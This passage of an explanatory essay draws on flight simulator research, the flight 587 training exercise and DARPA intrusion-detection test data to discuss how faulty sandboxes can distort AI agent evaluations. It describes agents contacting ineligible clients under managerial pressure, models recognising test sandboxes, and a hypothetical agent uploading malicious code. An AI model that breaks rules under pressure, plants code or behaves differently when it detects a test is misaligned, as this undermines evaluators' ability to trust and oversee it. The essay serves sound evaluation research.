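Noble cites a 1974 experiment by Jefferson Koonce as showing that motion matters somewhat for expert pilots and not at all for novices, almost the reverse of the 2012 conclusion. The findings may differ because experienced pilots fly better while the simulator is moving, even though training with motion doesn't improve their flying afterwards. An Army review found this pattern in the literature on helicopters.

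### Why some pilots still want motion

The US Air Line Pilots Association strongly opposes training or checking airline pilots in simulators without motion. According to Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, it argues that airline flying is now so safe that pilots rarely meet an emergency outside the simulator. It also argues that pilots who fly a simulator without motion will adapt to its absence and may then fly differently than they would in the air.

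Bürki-Cohen and colleagues reply that pilots who trained without motion had no trouble when it returned. They add that bodily sensations of movement can dangerously mislead pilots in cloud, where they learn to trust their instruments instead. Their own research center ran the experiments they are defending, but they have data on the point. The association's paper relied partly on a 1978 study that used a simulated Harrier jump jet and a much cruder display.

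However, the association's point about adaptation applies better to checking pilots than to training them. In the Volpe experiments, pilots reacted to engine failures slightly more slowly when the motion was off. The delay was too small to affect how well they controlled the aircraft, and training without motion did them no apparent harm. But an examiner who measured reaction time in a simulator without motion would get a biased result.

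Pilots' opinions of the motion are an unreliable guide to its value, since few pilots in the Volpe experiments noticed when it was off. In a Dutch experiment, participants reported feeling some physical motion 86% of the time when the simulator was not moving sideways or rolling. A wide, detailed view can produce a convincing illusion of movement by itself. AVweb describes a 1976 experiment in which researchers randomly reversed the direction of the cockpit's banking and no participant noticed.

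### Scenery, cheap trainers and radio calls

Better scenery has also improved real flying less than one might expect. *Flight Simulator Fidelity, Training Transfer, and the Role of Instructors* (Myers, Starr and Mullins, 2018) cites research on ground-attack bombing in which crews performed equally well after training with any of three widths of view. Other studies in the review found that neither the width of the view nor the detail of the scene affected transfer to the aircraft. The bombing researchers still thought a visual display was necessary for dangerous work close to the ground, such as fast military flying. Pilots need to see terrain to learn to judge their height above it, but they may not need to see it in fine detail.

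Myers and colleagues also collect evidence that fidelity does matter, though much of it doesn't concern later performance. Police officers who trained in a highly realistic simulator became more confident and said that nothing else had prepared them as well. That is a good result if the aim is confidence, but confident people can still be wrong. Other studies they cite found that pilots did worse in the simulator as its motion became less accurate, but this doesn't establish that they would have done worse in an aircraft.

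Cheap devices have done well in several experiments. Ortiz (1994), in *Effectiveness of PC-Based Flight Simulation*, trained students with an instrument-flying program on a personal computer and then tested them in small Cessna airplanes, where they performed significantly better than a control group. But Rantanen and Talleur, in *Incremental transfer and cost effectiveness of groundbased flight trainers*, reviewed 19 studies of transfer from ground trainers to airplanes, spread over 56 years, and found it difficult to draw clear conclusions about how best to use the trainers.

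Expensive simulators may leave out realistic radio communication, which pilots deal with on every flight. Longridge and colleagues asked 29 instructors from 14 airlines how they simulated it. Nearly always, the instructor sat behind the crew and played the air traffic controller while also running the simulator and watching the pilots. Only 38% simulated any radio calls to or from other aircraft or vehicles, so most crews didn't have to pick out their own instructions from everyone else's. Instructors thought this made the simulator too easy and left new pilots with an extra burden when they started real flights. This is opinion, not a measurement of how training transferred to real flying, but it suggests that the most expensive kinds of realism aren't always the most relevant.

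*Fidelity of simulation and transfer of training* (Gerathewhol, 1969) concluded that transfer is closely related to fidelity, which seems to contradict most of these findings. The difference may lie in the paper's definition of fidelity, which included psychological, physiological and operational realism but not physical similarity. A crude cockpit with busy radio traffic could score quite well by that definition.

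### The Army's review and the role of teaching

In 2006 and 2007, a US Army study group examined what the next generation of helicopter simulators would need, and asked the Army's research institute how realistic the simulators had to be. In *Fidelity Requirements for Army Aviation Training Devices*, Stewart, Johnson and Howse (2008) concluded that scientific evidence did not support the belief that a simulator has to replicate the aircraft to train people well. They reported that this belief was widespread among aviation trainers.

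The review also found that transfer experiments using real aircraft were rare. An earlier meta-analysis had found only seven with helicopters. Organizations usually buy simulators without testing whether they improve training, and manufacturers have little reason to run the tests. Many of the most realistic simulators don't record pilots' performance in a form that researchers can use, so there is more good research on cheap devices than on expensive ones. The belief therefore lacks support partly because few people have tested it. The review does not show that expensive simulators are never worth the money, and it recommends a full range of accurate cues, including motion, for practicing emergencies that are too dangerous to reproduce in flight.

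They think how people train matters more than how realistic the simulator is. They describe a simulator for B-52 aerial refueling that had a moving platform, a detailed cockpit and an excellent display for its time. At first, every student flew five or seven simulated missions, which had negligible benefit in the aircraft. The researcher Robert Nullmeyer then had students practice until they could hold contact with the tanker for three minutes without an error. With the same equipment, copilots training to become aircraft commanders now needed 40% fewer flights to become proficient.

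The Air Force had a similar success training crews for its Pave Low helicopter. They learned individual systems on simple devices, mastering each one before moving on, and then combined their skills in a full simulator. When the simulators were out of service, some crews had to train entirely in the helicopter. These crews were better at flying it, but they later needed 50 to 60 flying hours to qualify for combat, compared with 20 for those who had used the simulators. The groups were not randomly assigned, so other differences might explain part of the gap in hours.

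Instructors can also change how much a device helps. In an earlier experiment at Illinois, in 1969, 11 hours in the GAT-1 saved students 11 hours of flying. In the later experiment, the same time in the same model saved about 7. The difference could be chance, but Povenmire and Roscoe suspected that the instructors had lost their enthusiasm for the trainers, which were no longer new and often broke down. Noble points out that the instructors had no standard lesson plan for the device, so the results may partly reflect how well they taught with it. This is a problem for the whole literature, because differences between the courses can easily be mistaken for differences between the simulators.

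Research on medical simulation mostly agrees. Myers and colleagues cite Norman, Dore and Grierson (2012), who found that realistic simulators had no significant advantage over simple ones for teaching clinical tasks to medical students. This fits the earlier finding by Hamstra and colleagues that realism and educational effectiveness appeared to be independent. In another study, students who practiced on a simulator of the heart and lungs did better than students who had no simulator, but had limited ability to apply what they learned to other problems. The agreement is encouraging because clinical skills are so different from flying. But these are also studies of learning, so they can't show whether a student's behavior with a mannequin predicts their behavior with a real patient.

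### What this means for agent tests

The flight research suggests that designers of agent sandboxes should focus on the features the task depends on. Researchers who built networked air combat trainers, for example, modeled the throttle, control stick and outside view in detail but left out the landing gear and rudder pedals. A sandbox for an agent that repairs databases probably needs a real database more than a convincing company logo.

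Which features matter depends on what the test is for. Suppose testers want to know whether an agent can get malicious code into a public software project. The test project has to accept and reject changes as a real one would, but the names of its maintainers hardly matter. If the testers want to know whether the agent would choose to do it, the names could matter a lot, along with the project's history and how quickly people reply, because the agent might use any of these to judge whether real people would suffer. A test of conduct therefore has to get more things right than a test of skill, including anything that bears on permission, harm or the chance of being caught.

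The flight experiments that found less realism to be sufficient were about learning, so they also don't show that a crude sandbox is good enough for testing AI. Learning can tolerate a lot of error because a student who picks up most of a skill on a simple device can learn the rest in the airplane, and the experiment counts the hours saved. A test has no later stage in which someone corrects the simulation's errors, so those errors affect the result.

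Noble describes an experiment by Laughery, Ditzian and Houtman (1982) that shows the difference clearly. The subjects were 30 airmen who operate the boom through which a tanker refuels other aircraft in flight, and all had already qualified to refuel the B-52 bomber. Twenty of them practiced refueling other aircraft, including the F-4 fighter, in a trainer, while the other ten received only a briefing. In the air, 10 of the 19 trainer students with recorded results qualified on the F-4, compared with 2 of the 10 who had only the briefing. The trainer was evidently useful, but everyone who used it had already passed on the F-4 in the trainer, so a forecast based on those passes would have been that all 19 would qualify in the air.

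Before Nullmeyer changed the course, the B-52 trainer had the opposite problem. It apparently predicted how well students would do in the aircraft but taught them very little. Students who did well in the trainer also did well in the aircraft, and those who did badly in the trainer did badly in the aircraft too.

A simple device can sometimes predict well too. In the 1969 Illinois experiment, predictions made after a student's first two hours in a ground trainer had a correlation of 0.50 with the number of hours the student needed to pass, while predictions made after two hours in the airplane had no significant correlation. Real flying isn't always a better test, perhaps because weather and traffic make early lessons hard to compare.

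However, the trainers were used to predict which students would learn faster, and a device can rank people correctly even if it is wrong about how well each will do. A crude sandbox might likewise rank several models correctly by how often they misbehave without giving the right rate for any of them. Even the ranking would be doubtful if some models recognized the sandbox more often than others, as Järviniemi and colleagues found with Anthropic's newer models. Student pilots have no comparable reason to fly differently in a crude trainer.

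The pilots who failed to notice that their cockpit was banking the wrong way are a poor guide to what a model will overlook. Noble argues that predicting how experts will perform requires high fidelity, because experts notice and use cues that beginners miss. Current models are closer to experts in this respect, at least with computers. For example, GPT-6 Astra noticed when a simulated machine returned an incorrect file hash, which most people would have missed.

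A laboratory can learn whether a sandbox feature affects its agent's conduct by running the agent in two copies of the sandbox that differ only in that feature. But both copies are simulations, so this is equivalent to a quasi-transfer experiment. The comparison by Ahlqvist and colleagues had the same limit. Their more realistic audit stood in for deployment, as a moving simulator stands in for an airplane, and it could have faults that neither version of the test would reveal.

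## What happens when the simulated environment responds wrongly

Engineers fit a flight model to measurements taken mostly in ordinary flying, where the model can be very accurate. If a pilot takes the simulator outside those conditions, the computer still has to supply a number for every instrument, so it may extend the fitted curves. The readings look as smooth and precise as before, but they can be badly wrong.

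Stalls are a simple example. A wing's lift rises roughly in proportion to the angle at which it meets the air, until the airflow breaks away and the lift falls. Suppose a simulator's data stop at 12 degrees, where the lift is 1.2 units, and the real wing stalls at 15. If the software extends the straight line, it will give 2.0 units at 20 degrees, when the real wing might produce only about 1. The program shows no error message, because it is doing what it was written to do. A pilot could wrongly learn from this that pulling the nose up harder will keep the aircraft flying.

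Simulators are most likely to respond wrongly in emergencies, which are also what they are most useful for. Timson and colleagues point out that the data needed to validate a simulation of these situations are often missing. Aircraft in service don't carry the equipment to collect these data, so even after a real accident, engineers have only what the flight recorder captured.

### The simulator exercise before flight 587

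On November 12, 2001, American Airlines flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, lost its tail fin shortly after takeoff from Kennedy airport in New York and crashed into a residential area. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and looked closely at the first officer's simulator training. Its report, *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), describes an exercise in which the simulator was designed to respond wrongly.

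American Airlines started developing its Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program in 1996. Loss of control was then the leading factor in accidents to large airliners, and their pilots generally had no training in recovering from an upset, such as a very steep bank. In one exercise, the instructor told the crew they were taking off behind a heavy jet and warned them about its wake, the swirling air an aircraft leaves behind. The instructor then pressed a button, and the simulated airplane rolled about 10 degrees one way, then past 90 degrees the other way.

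To make sure the airplane rolled to 90 degrees, American Airlines programmed the simulator to suppress the pilot's roll and rudder controls until the bank reached 50 degrees or 10 seconds had passed. Control then returned over 1.3 seconds, by which time the airplane usually had enough momentum to keep rolling that far. Nobody told the pilots about the suppression, although instructors commonly told them to react quickly.

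A wake is very unlikely to do this to an airplane as large as an A300. In the few reports that pilots of large airliners filed between 1988 and 1999, the bank was usually 30 degrees or less and never more than 60. Pilots could also conclude from the exercise that large wheel and pedal movements were safe, because these did nothing at first and then helped level the airplane, without the violent response a real airplane would have.

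In December 2002, six pilots working with the investigators flew the exercise repeatedly in American's simulator. In four of the trials, the investigators told them which controls to use, ranging from part of the wheel's travel and no rudder to full wheel and full rudder. The average maximum bank was between 104 and 107 degrees with all four methods, so the pilots' choice of controls made almost no difference to how far the simulated aircraft rolled.

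The investigators also found an apparently unintended fault in the simulator. On the A300-600, the rudder pedals can move less as speed increases, and at 240 knots they should have stopped at 7.9 degrees. Pilots in the simulator pushed them to between 10.3 and 18.9 degrees, because the software made the simulated control cables stretch too much. Some of the pilots didn't notice that they had gone past a stop.

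The FAA did its annual evaluation of American's A300 simulator on September 7, 2001, about two months before the accident. Its standard tests didn't cover such extreme attitudes, and manufacturers had provided no flight-test data for them. The FAA left each airline to decide whether its simulators could support these exercises. American's manager of simulation engineering said that the airline's maneuvers had stayed within the range of valid data.

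Others had doubted this years earlier. Airbus's chief test pilot wrote in 1997 that training simulators were "particularly inaccurate for large sideslip angles", which occur when an airplane moves partly sideways through the air. That same year, a senior manager at American warned that the airline's simulators did not accurately reproduce the airplane's behavior when the wing met the air at a steep angle, and were "very likely" to give pilots false confidence. They had to know about airplanes and simulators to see the problem, and a pilot who had just completed the exercise successfully would have had little reason to suspect it.

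### What the investigators established about flight 587

The first officer was flying when the airplane met the wake of a Japan Air Lines jet that had taken off just before it. The airplane was already banked 23 degrees to the left, and the wake would have rolled it about 10 degrees farther. He turned the wheel rapidly to the right and pushed the right rudder pedal, then pushed the pedals fully back and forth until the fin broke off, 6.5 seconds after the first push. The fin failed at about twice the greatest load its designers expected in service. If he had stopped pushing the pedals at any time before the fin broke, the airplane would have straightened itself out.

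The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the loss of the fin under loads created by the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs". It named the rudder system's design and elements of American's training program as contributing factors. The A300-600 had the lightest pedal forces of the airliners the investigators compared, and at 240 knots its pedals reached their stops after about 30% of the movement available on the ground. A pilot could therefore apply full rudder while thinking he was using only a third of it.

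The evidence for what the first officer did is strong, but much weaker for why he did it. The NTSB said the simulator exercise "could have" given him an exaggerated view of wake turbulence and led him to respond in ways that would have surprising effects in flight. He had gone through this training four times. Because the exercise had shown a small roll one way followed by a large one the other way, he may have thought the wake was causing the violent motion when his own pedal inputs were causing it. But nobody could ask him, and a single accident provides no comparison group of pilots who skipped the exercise.

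One captain recalled a 1997 flight in a Boeing 727 on which the first officer responded to a wake with rapid, alternating full pushes of the rudder pedals. When the captain questioned him, the first officer insisted that American's program had taught him to use the rudder that way. This is good evidence that the program influenced him, but not necessarily that the simulator did. He attended the classroom course in March 1997 and had his first simulator session in November, so on that flight he may have been following only what he had learned in class.

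The NTSB's members disagreed about the order of the contributing factors. Carol Carmody, joined by one other member, wanted the training program listed before the rudder design. She argued that investigators had found no unusual use of the rudder by this pilot before the training, and that the rudder system had not been an issue in some 16 million hours of experience until a pilot with that training flew it. Her second argument seems weak, because the report lists a similar incident from 1991, before American's program existed. Pilots of the German airline Interflug moved the rudder back and forth during a loss of control in the closely related A310, and the load on the fin exceeded the strength it was required to have.

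After the accident, American changed the exercise. The instructor now puts the simulator into an upset, freezes it while the pilot studies the situation, then releases the controls for the recovery. The instructor also no longer describes the exercise as a takeoff behind a heavy jet. The NTSB suggested that simulators without motion, or even simple computer displays, might be better for teaching pilots about upsets because they were less likely to introduce incorrect information. Leaving out a response can be safer than simulating it incorrectly, because the pilot knows it is missing.

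### Stalls and the 737 MAX simulators

American Airlines left full stalls out of its simulator training because its simulators could not reproduce them. A 1995 FAA bulletin had nevertheless listed full stalls among the hazardous situations airlines might practice in simulators. Airplane manufacturers also wanted upset training in simulators to end at the stall warning.

This avoided teaching pilots something false, but they still needed to know how to recover from a stall. In May 1997, another American A300 slowed too much and stalled near West Palm Beach, Florida, injuring two people. The NTSB attributed the accident partly to the crew's failure to use proper recovery techniques. It did not blame simulator training, and more realistic simulated stalls might not have prevented the accident, but the case shows that pilots can end up outside the range of the data whether or not they have trained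 for it.

US rules now require extended models for simulators used to train full stalls. These models need only follow the correct trend beyond the stall angle, but the most important thing for a pilot to learn is that lift falls and the controls become less effective.

More recently, in May 2019, after two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX, Boeing said it had corrected the software in the airplane's simulators. According to Africanews' *Boeing says it has corrected simulator software of 737 MAX jets* (2019), a spokesman said the changes would make the simulator representative across different flight conditions. They would also improve how it reproduced the forces on the manual trim wheel, which pilots can turn to help control whether the nose points up or down.

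A second news report, *Boeing acknowledges flaw in 737 MAX simulator software*, says the software had been unable to reproduce some conditions similar to those in the crashes. This is the report's paraphrase, and Boeing's quoted words are vaguer. Boeing did not say when it learned of the problem or whether it had told regulators.

Neither news report identifies the simulators as a cause of the crashes. The second says that much of the blame for the Ethiopian Airlines crash has fallen on MCAS, software in the airplane itself. Showing that the simulators contributed would require evidence that the crews had trained with the faulty wheel forces and would have acted differently after training with correct ones. It is still worrying that airlines were using simulators with incorrect forces on a wheel that pilots rarely touch but may badly need in an emergency.

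### Lasers, leaves and routers

Soldiers can train with lasers attached to their rifles and sensors on their clothing that register hits. The system works reasonably well in the open, but leaves block the laser, while a rifle bullet can go straight through them. A soldier behind a bush may therefore be safe in the exercise but in great danger in battle. The equipment can't distinguish a shot blocked by leaves from a miss, so someone who studied only the record of hits might conclude that bushes were good protection.

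A simulated network can mislead in a similar way. In a denial-of-service attack, an attacker floods a system with traffic so that other people can't use it. The result may depend on what a router, which passes data between networks, does when its memory for waiting data fills up. A simulator might treat the router as a simple queue, while an emulation might run routing software on an ordinary computer with a different amount of memory. A commercial router might have limits that neither includes. The same attack could then succeed in one environment and fail in another, even though each produced clean measurements.

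*Navigating Challenges and Opportunities in the Cyber Domain With Sim2real Techniques* (Nack and Bastian, 2024) reports that advanced cyber simulators and emulators are in limited supply. It also reports that methods for carrying results from simulation into reality are well established in robotics but remain largely unexplored in cybersecurity. These gaps are a reason to be careful with results from cyber ranges.

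### Four silent faults in an agent sandbox

An AI sandbox can have the same kind of fault without any unusual physics. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) describes a simulated Hong Kong investment firm with 415 contacts in its database. An agent had to email a quarterly update to existing clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing. A simulated manager then pressed it to reach more people, without telling it to break a rule.

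The study was mainly about whether it helps to state the limits of a task. With six messages from the manager, the agent contacted people it shouldn't have in 13 of 15 runs without the eligibility rules in its instructions, and in 4 of 15 with them. (The abstract gives two instead of four, which appears to be the result with only three messages.) During the pilot stage, Voroshilov had also found four faults in the sandbox, each of which affected the agent's behavior while looking like a legitimate response. The last column below gives the most likely misreading of each fault.

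| Fault | What the agent saw | How it could mislead researchers |
|---|---|---|
| The search tool returned an empty list if it didn't recognize the form of a query | A reasonable question seemed to have no matches | The agent might relax its criteria, which would look like disregard for the rules |
| The search tool ignored misspelled field names | A search meant to select certain contacts returned the entire database | A typing error could look like a decision to contact everyone |
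| Every portfolio lookup returned the same plausible figures | Looking up the wrong portfolio gave no sign of a mistake | The agent would look careless for missing errors that it could not have detected |
| The database stored contacts in the order in which a script had created them | A broader search still returned the 50 most compliant contacts | The agent would look well behaved because it could not reach the others |

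The second fault could make a careful agent look dangerous. The fourth could hide that an agent was dangerous, because it left the sandbox unable to measure whether the agent would contact ineligible people. No test had failed, and Voroshilov found the fourth fault only by looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent.

It would have been easy to mistake this fault for good behavior, because the faulty sandbox would have produced a wide search and no improper emails whatever the agent was inclined to do. In the corrected sandbox, the agent also often searched more widely than it should have and then didn't email the ineligible people it found. With the rules stated and six messages from the manager, it widened its search in all 15 runs but contacted ineligible people in only four. That looks like restraint, and the agent's written refusals support this reading.

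Voroshilov invalidated six pilot runs and discarded another 45. The corrected sandbox makes every failure explicit, and a script carries out 15 checks before each run. The program that analysed the sandbox's records also had errors, which correcting the sandbox could not fix. A summary table left out one type of breach, so it showed zeros for a problem that occurred in 17 of 20 runs. The analysis also counted emails that a safeguard had blocked as sent, which reversed the result of a comparison between safeguards.

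The study's only author has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance and scored the results without a second rater. These are reasons for caution about how well the proposed safeguards work. They matter less for the account of the faults, because it was embarrassing to publish and meant losing 51 runs. The main limitation is that nobody knows whether the audit found every fault.

### When a language model writes the results

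Voroshilov's faults apparently came from ordinary program code. In sandboxes like the one UK AISI used to test Astra, a language model writes the results of the agent's commands, which makes similar faults more likely.

A real computer returns an error if someone tries to run a program that isn't installed. A language model simulating that computer can do the same, but it can just as easily generate what the program would probably have displayed. Like a flight model used outside the range of its data, it always produces an answer, and its answers are equally fluent whether or not they are right. If it has no data on a client's returns, it may generate a typical figure, and then give much the same figure for another client.

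A real computer stores the state of its files, accounts and permissions, but a model that simulates a computer has to infer that state from the conversation. If the agent deletes a file on turn 12 and lists the folder on turn 90, the file may be there again. Contradictions like this can show the agent that it is in a simulation, and even if it doesn't notice them, it will be making decisions based on false information.

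The model's assumptions about the scenario can also produce something like the fourth fault. Suppose an agent tries to upload malicious code to a simulated software project. The auditor model may write a rejection on the assumption that a well-run project would reject the code, even though the real project might have accepted it. If the agent then gives up, the test records a failed attack, or no attack if the agent only checked whether an upload was possible. An auditor biased toward interesting transcripts could make the opposite mistake and let an implausible attack succeed. In both cases, a judge who reads only the transcript sees a convincing exchange and has no independent record of what should have happened.

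### Checks on how a sandbox responds

The simplest check is to make errors visible to researchers, but the agent should see only the errors that the real system would show. If the real database rejects a misspelled field name, the simulated one should too. Some real systems silently ignore such mistakes, and a faithful sandbox would have to do the same, but it should still record them so that researchers can tell a typing error from a decision.

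Ordinary software can keep the state consistent by storing the files, messages and permissions, while a language model writes only the parts that need conversation, such as a colleague's reply. Researchers can then make a change and check its effect. If the agent sends an email, it should appear in the sent folder, and if the agent loses permission to read a file, its next attempt should fail. Researchers should repeat these tests late in a long run, when a model is more likely to have lost track of the state.

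An audit for ways in which the environment protects the agent should include a scripted agent that misbehaves on purpose. In the investment firm, the script would search for every contact and email them all. If the log then showed no ineligible recipients, either the sandbox or the scoring would be at fault. A second script should follow the rules exactly, to count the breaches the sandbox reports when none are intended. Voroshilov's ten runs without pressure from the manager had a similar purpose. Each still produced one to five questionable emails, because the database deliberately contained contradictory duplicate records. Without that baseline, evaluators could easily have counted those emails as a decision by the agent to widen its audience.

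The flight 587 exercise is a reason to check for the opposite problem too. American's simulator disabled the normal controls before pilots practiced a drastic recovery. A sandbox is similar if every legitimate route fails, for example because the simulated help desk never answers and every permitted tool returns an error. If an agent then breaks a rule, researchers may get useful evidence of what it does when nothing else works, but they learn little about how often it would break the rule in a workplace where the help desk answers. They should therefore confirm that at least one acceptable way of finishing or stopping the task works, unless they have removed it on purpose and say so.

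They can also test the sandbox the way the investigators tested the simulator, by giving it very different inputs and comparing the outcomes. If a careful script and a reckless one get nearly the same results, as the pilots did with their four recovery methods, the environment isn't really responding to what the agent does. This test would have exposed the identical portfolio figures within minutes.

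Nack and Bastian describe another method, domain randomization, which comes from robotics. Engineers train a model in many simulations with different random features, such as lighting and textures, so that it doesn't depend on the details of any one of them. Testers could similarly compare many copies of a sandbox instead of two, each with the contacts in a different order. This would probably have revealed Voroshilov's fourth fault, but not a search tool that hid ineligible contacts in every copy.

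## Artificial patterns in cyber ranges and test data

Test results can be misleading even when a simulated computer responds correctly to every command, if the network around it is too quiet. Attacks stand out on a network without ordinary traffic, so the builders of a cyber range also have to simulate the activity of office workers. If they make some part of this activity too regular, they create an artifact, a pattern that exists only because someone built the environment or data for a test.

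### How builders simulate users

*Operational Exercise Integration Recommendations for DoD Cyber Ranges* (Hwang and Bush, 2015) compares four kinds of software for generating activity. A stub sends the same fixed response every time, and a fuzzer sends random values in a valid format. A replayer plays back recorded traffic, which is realistic but can't respond to anything. If a defender shuts down a mail server, the recorded users go on sending mail through it. A simulator can respond, because it produces new activity from a model of how people and systems behave. It is expensive, though, because its builders have to understand the behavior in detail and have experts check the model.

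Cost has often limited realism. In *A Survey of Cyber Ranges and Testbeds*, Davis and Magrath (2013) report that isolated test networks have historically been small and overly simple, and question whether results from them apply to real networks.

LARIAT, the Lincoln Laboratory simulator that Braje describes, operates real programs. Its developers start with small actions, such as opening a web page or typing in a document. They combine these into tasks, such as researching a topic and writing it up, and combine the tasks into a role for a virtual user, such as an intelligence officer. A virtual user can switch to webmail if its company's mail server fails. For programs that other software can't control directly, a separate tool finds the buttons in the screen image and sends mouse clicks and keystrokes.

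Real programs produce more complete network traffic. When a real browser opens a page, it also looks up the site's address. Software that writes the traffic directly would include that lookup only if its designer had thought of it. But every virtual user needs a complete operating system, so the same hardware produces less traffic. In 2016, the developers were also still working on virtual users that could react to a pop-up message.

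LARIAT checks its configuration before an exercise starts. During the exercise, each virtual user regularly reports whether it is running with the right settings, and staff can watch graphs of what the users are doing. In one exercise, the number of successful web visits dropped sharply about halfway through, perhaps because a server was overloaded. These checks are good at finding virtual users that have stopped working. But Braje reports no comparison between their activity and that of real employees, so the checks could miss an artificial pattern that was there from the start.

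### The DARPA evaluations

Lincoln Laboratory had already simulated users on a large scale in 1998 and 1999, when it evaluated intrusion detection systems for DARPA, a US military research agency. These systems are programs that look for attacks in network traffic or in a computer's own records. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, explains why the laboratory didn't use real traffic. Recording a working network while attacking it would have exposed private information and might have damaged the network. Removing the private information from old recordings would have meant examining every email and file transfer, and inserting attacks into the recordings could have created artifacts. The laboratory therefore used a private network to generate both the normal traffic and the attacks.

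The network imitated a small Air Force base connected to the internet. Modified operating systems made a few machines look like thousands. Programs simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers, using commands, login times and session lengths typical of each type of user. Simulated programmers edited and compiled code, while many other users mainly sent email and browsed. The emails were a mix of real messages from public mailing lists and artificial text in which words and pairs of words occurred about as often as in a sample of roughly 10,000 real messages. The web pages were copied from thousands of real sites. People did the jobs that were too complicated to automate, such as upgrading software.

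The designers tried to avoid obvious clues. Some attacks used X Windows, a system for displaying programs across a network, so the designers had some ordinary users generate X Windows traffic too. Otherwise, any X Windows traffic would have identified an attack.

In 1998, six research groups tuned their systems on seven weeks of data with the attacks labeled, then searched two weeks of unlabeled data. With about 10 false alarms a day, the best systems found 63% to 93% of attacks of the kinds in the labeled data, depending on the category. They missed roughly half of the new attacks in two important categories. These results seemed to show which systems worked and what researchers should improve, if the simulated base was realistic enough.

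### McHugh's critique

In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh argued that nobody had shown this. He was particularly concerned about false alarms. Normal traffic causes these, so a false alarm rate measured on artificial traffic is informative only if real traffic sets off the detector about as often. The laboratory had matched the words in emails and the use of common commands, but a detector may react to neither. McHugh found no published evidence that the laboratory had compared false alarms on real and artificial traffic, or run a pilot study to validate the data.

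McHugh gave several reasons to expect a difference. Badly written software puts a lot of malformed and otherwise strange traffic on real networks, and some of it looks just like an attack. As far as he could tell, the designers hadn't considered including it. The simulated base also had suspiciously little traffic. On four days that he checked, it averaged between about 9 and 51 kilobits per second, although the base supposedly had hundreds of workstations. A single building at Portland State University, with about 100 workstations, averaged around 500 kilobits per second. A detector that raised 10 false alarms a day on the simulated base might raise 100 or more in that building, even if the traffic differed only in volume.

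The attacks also underrepresented scans for weaknesses, which are by far the most common hostile activity on real networks but made up only 64 of the roughly 300 attacks. The overall detection rate therefore depended heavily on the designers' chosen mix of attacks. According to McHugh, Lincoln Laboratory staff played down the overall rate at a 1999 meeting, but DARPA clearly wanted a single number for comparing systems. Most of the attacks were also aimed at a few machines, so a research group could have reduced its false alarms by ignoring the other machines, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing so.

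His critique showed that the data might be misleading, but not that it was. He answered "Perhaps and perhaps not" to the question of whether the artificial environment mattered.

### A detector that looked at one byte

Mahoney and Chan (2003) tested this in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* by building a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It examined one byte of the first packet in each incoming connection. During training on attack-free traffic, it recorded which of the byte's 256 possible values appeared, and afterwards it raised an alarm whenever a new value appeared.

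The best version looked at the third byte of the sender's internet address (the 2 in 192.0.2.10). It found 79 of 177 attacks (45%), with 43 false alarms. The four best systems in the official 1999 evaluation had found between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect, with up to 100 false alarms. Mahoney and Chan picked the best byte after seeing the results, but this made little difference, since the versions that used the other three bytes each found at least 64 attacks.

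Many of these successes made no sense. For example, the detector caught attacks on a public web server because they came from unfamiliar addresses, but a real public website gets visits from unfamiliar addresses all the time. To find out why the detector had worked, Mahoney and Chan compared the simulated traffic with traffic from their department's main server at the Florida Institute of Technology.

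| Feature | Different values in simulated traffic | Different values in real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses of computers opening connections | 29 | 24,924 |
| Amount of data the sender says it can receive | 7 | 523 |
| Time-to-live counter | 9 | 177 |
| Program named in a web request | 5 | 807 |
| Computer name in one type of mail greeting | 3 | 1,839 |
| Version of SSH, a secure login program | 1 | 32 |

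Some of the difference may not be due to simulation, because the real traffic was about three years newer and came from a single server. The real sample was also larger for most features. But the simulated mail traffic had more requests than the real mail traffic (18,241 against 12,911) and still used only three names in that greeting.

New values also appeared at a different pace. Half of the simulated addresses turned up in the first 0.1% of the traffic, and the list soon stopped growing. In the real traffic, 53% of the addresses appeared only in the second half. A detector trained on the simulation could therefore learn a complete list of normal addresses, which is impossible on a public server.

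Real users and programs also made mistakes that the simulated ones did not. Some real web requests contained the misspelling "Connnection", and about 0.02% of certain packets failed a basic check for transmission errors. The simulated week that Mahoney and Chan checked contained no such failures, although the designers had deliberately added other kinds of errors.

### How a useless detector gets a high score

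Another artifact involved the time-to-live counter, a number in each packet that falls by one at every router so that lost packets expire. In many attacks, the counter was one lower than in normal traffic. Mahoney and Chan think this happened because the laboratory generated attacks and normal traffic on different machines.

An invented example shows how much this can distort a score. Suppose a test contains 10,000 connections, of which 100 are attacks. All the normal connections arrive with a counter of 127. The designers launched 80 attacks from a machine one router farther away, so these arrive with 126, while the other 20 arrive with 127. One detector raises an alarm whenever the counter is 126, so it finds 80 attacks with no false alarms. Another analyzes the purpose of each connection and finds 50 attacks with 20 false alarms.

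Suppose both detectors move to a real network with the same number of connections and attacks. The senders are at many different distances, so 3% of normal connections and 3% of attacks arrive with 126. For simplicity, we assume the second detector performs as it did before.

| Detector and setting | Attacks found, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 | Alarms that are real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
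| Counter, in the test | 80 | 0 | 100% |
| Analysis, in the test | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| Counter, on the real network | 3 | 297 | 1% |
| Analysis, on the real network | 50 | 20 | 71% |

In the test, the counter detector is clearly better. On the real network, its 300 alarms include three attacks, the number expected from picking 300 connections at random. The test measured how well each detector recognized the designers' second machine. This can happen without anyone cheating, because a program that learns from data will use whichever pattern best separates the two groups.

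### What happened when real traffic was added

Mahoney and Chan repeated their tests after mixing the simulated traffic with an equal number of hours of real traffic, adjusting the times so that the two appeared simultaneous. The detector that had found 79 attacks now found none. It also raised no false alarms, presumably because the real training traffic had already contained all 256 values. The version that used the time-to-live counter had found 24 attacks with 4 false alarms, but now found only 5 attacks with 43 false alarms.

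More serious detectors also found far fewer attacks in the mixed data. LERAD, an earlier system by Mahoney and Chan that learns rules about normal connections, found 87 attacks in the simulated data and 30 in the mixed data, with 100 false alarms allowed in each. However, they judged that 83% of the detections in the mixed data relied on a feature with a plausible connection to the attack, compared with 56% in the simulated data. They admit that their criteria were somewhat subjective.

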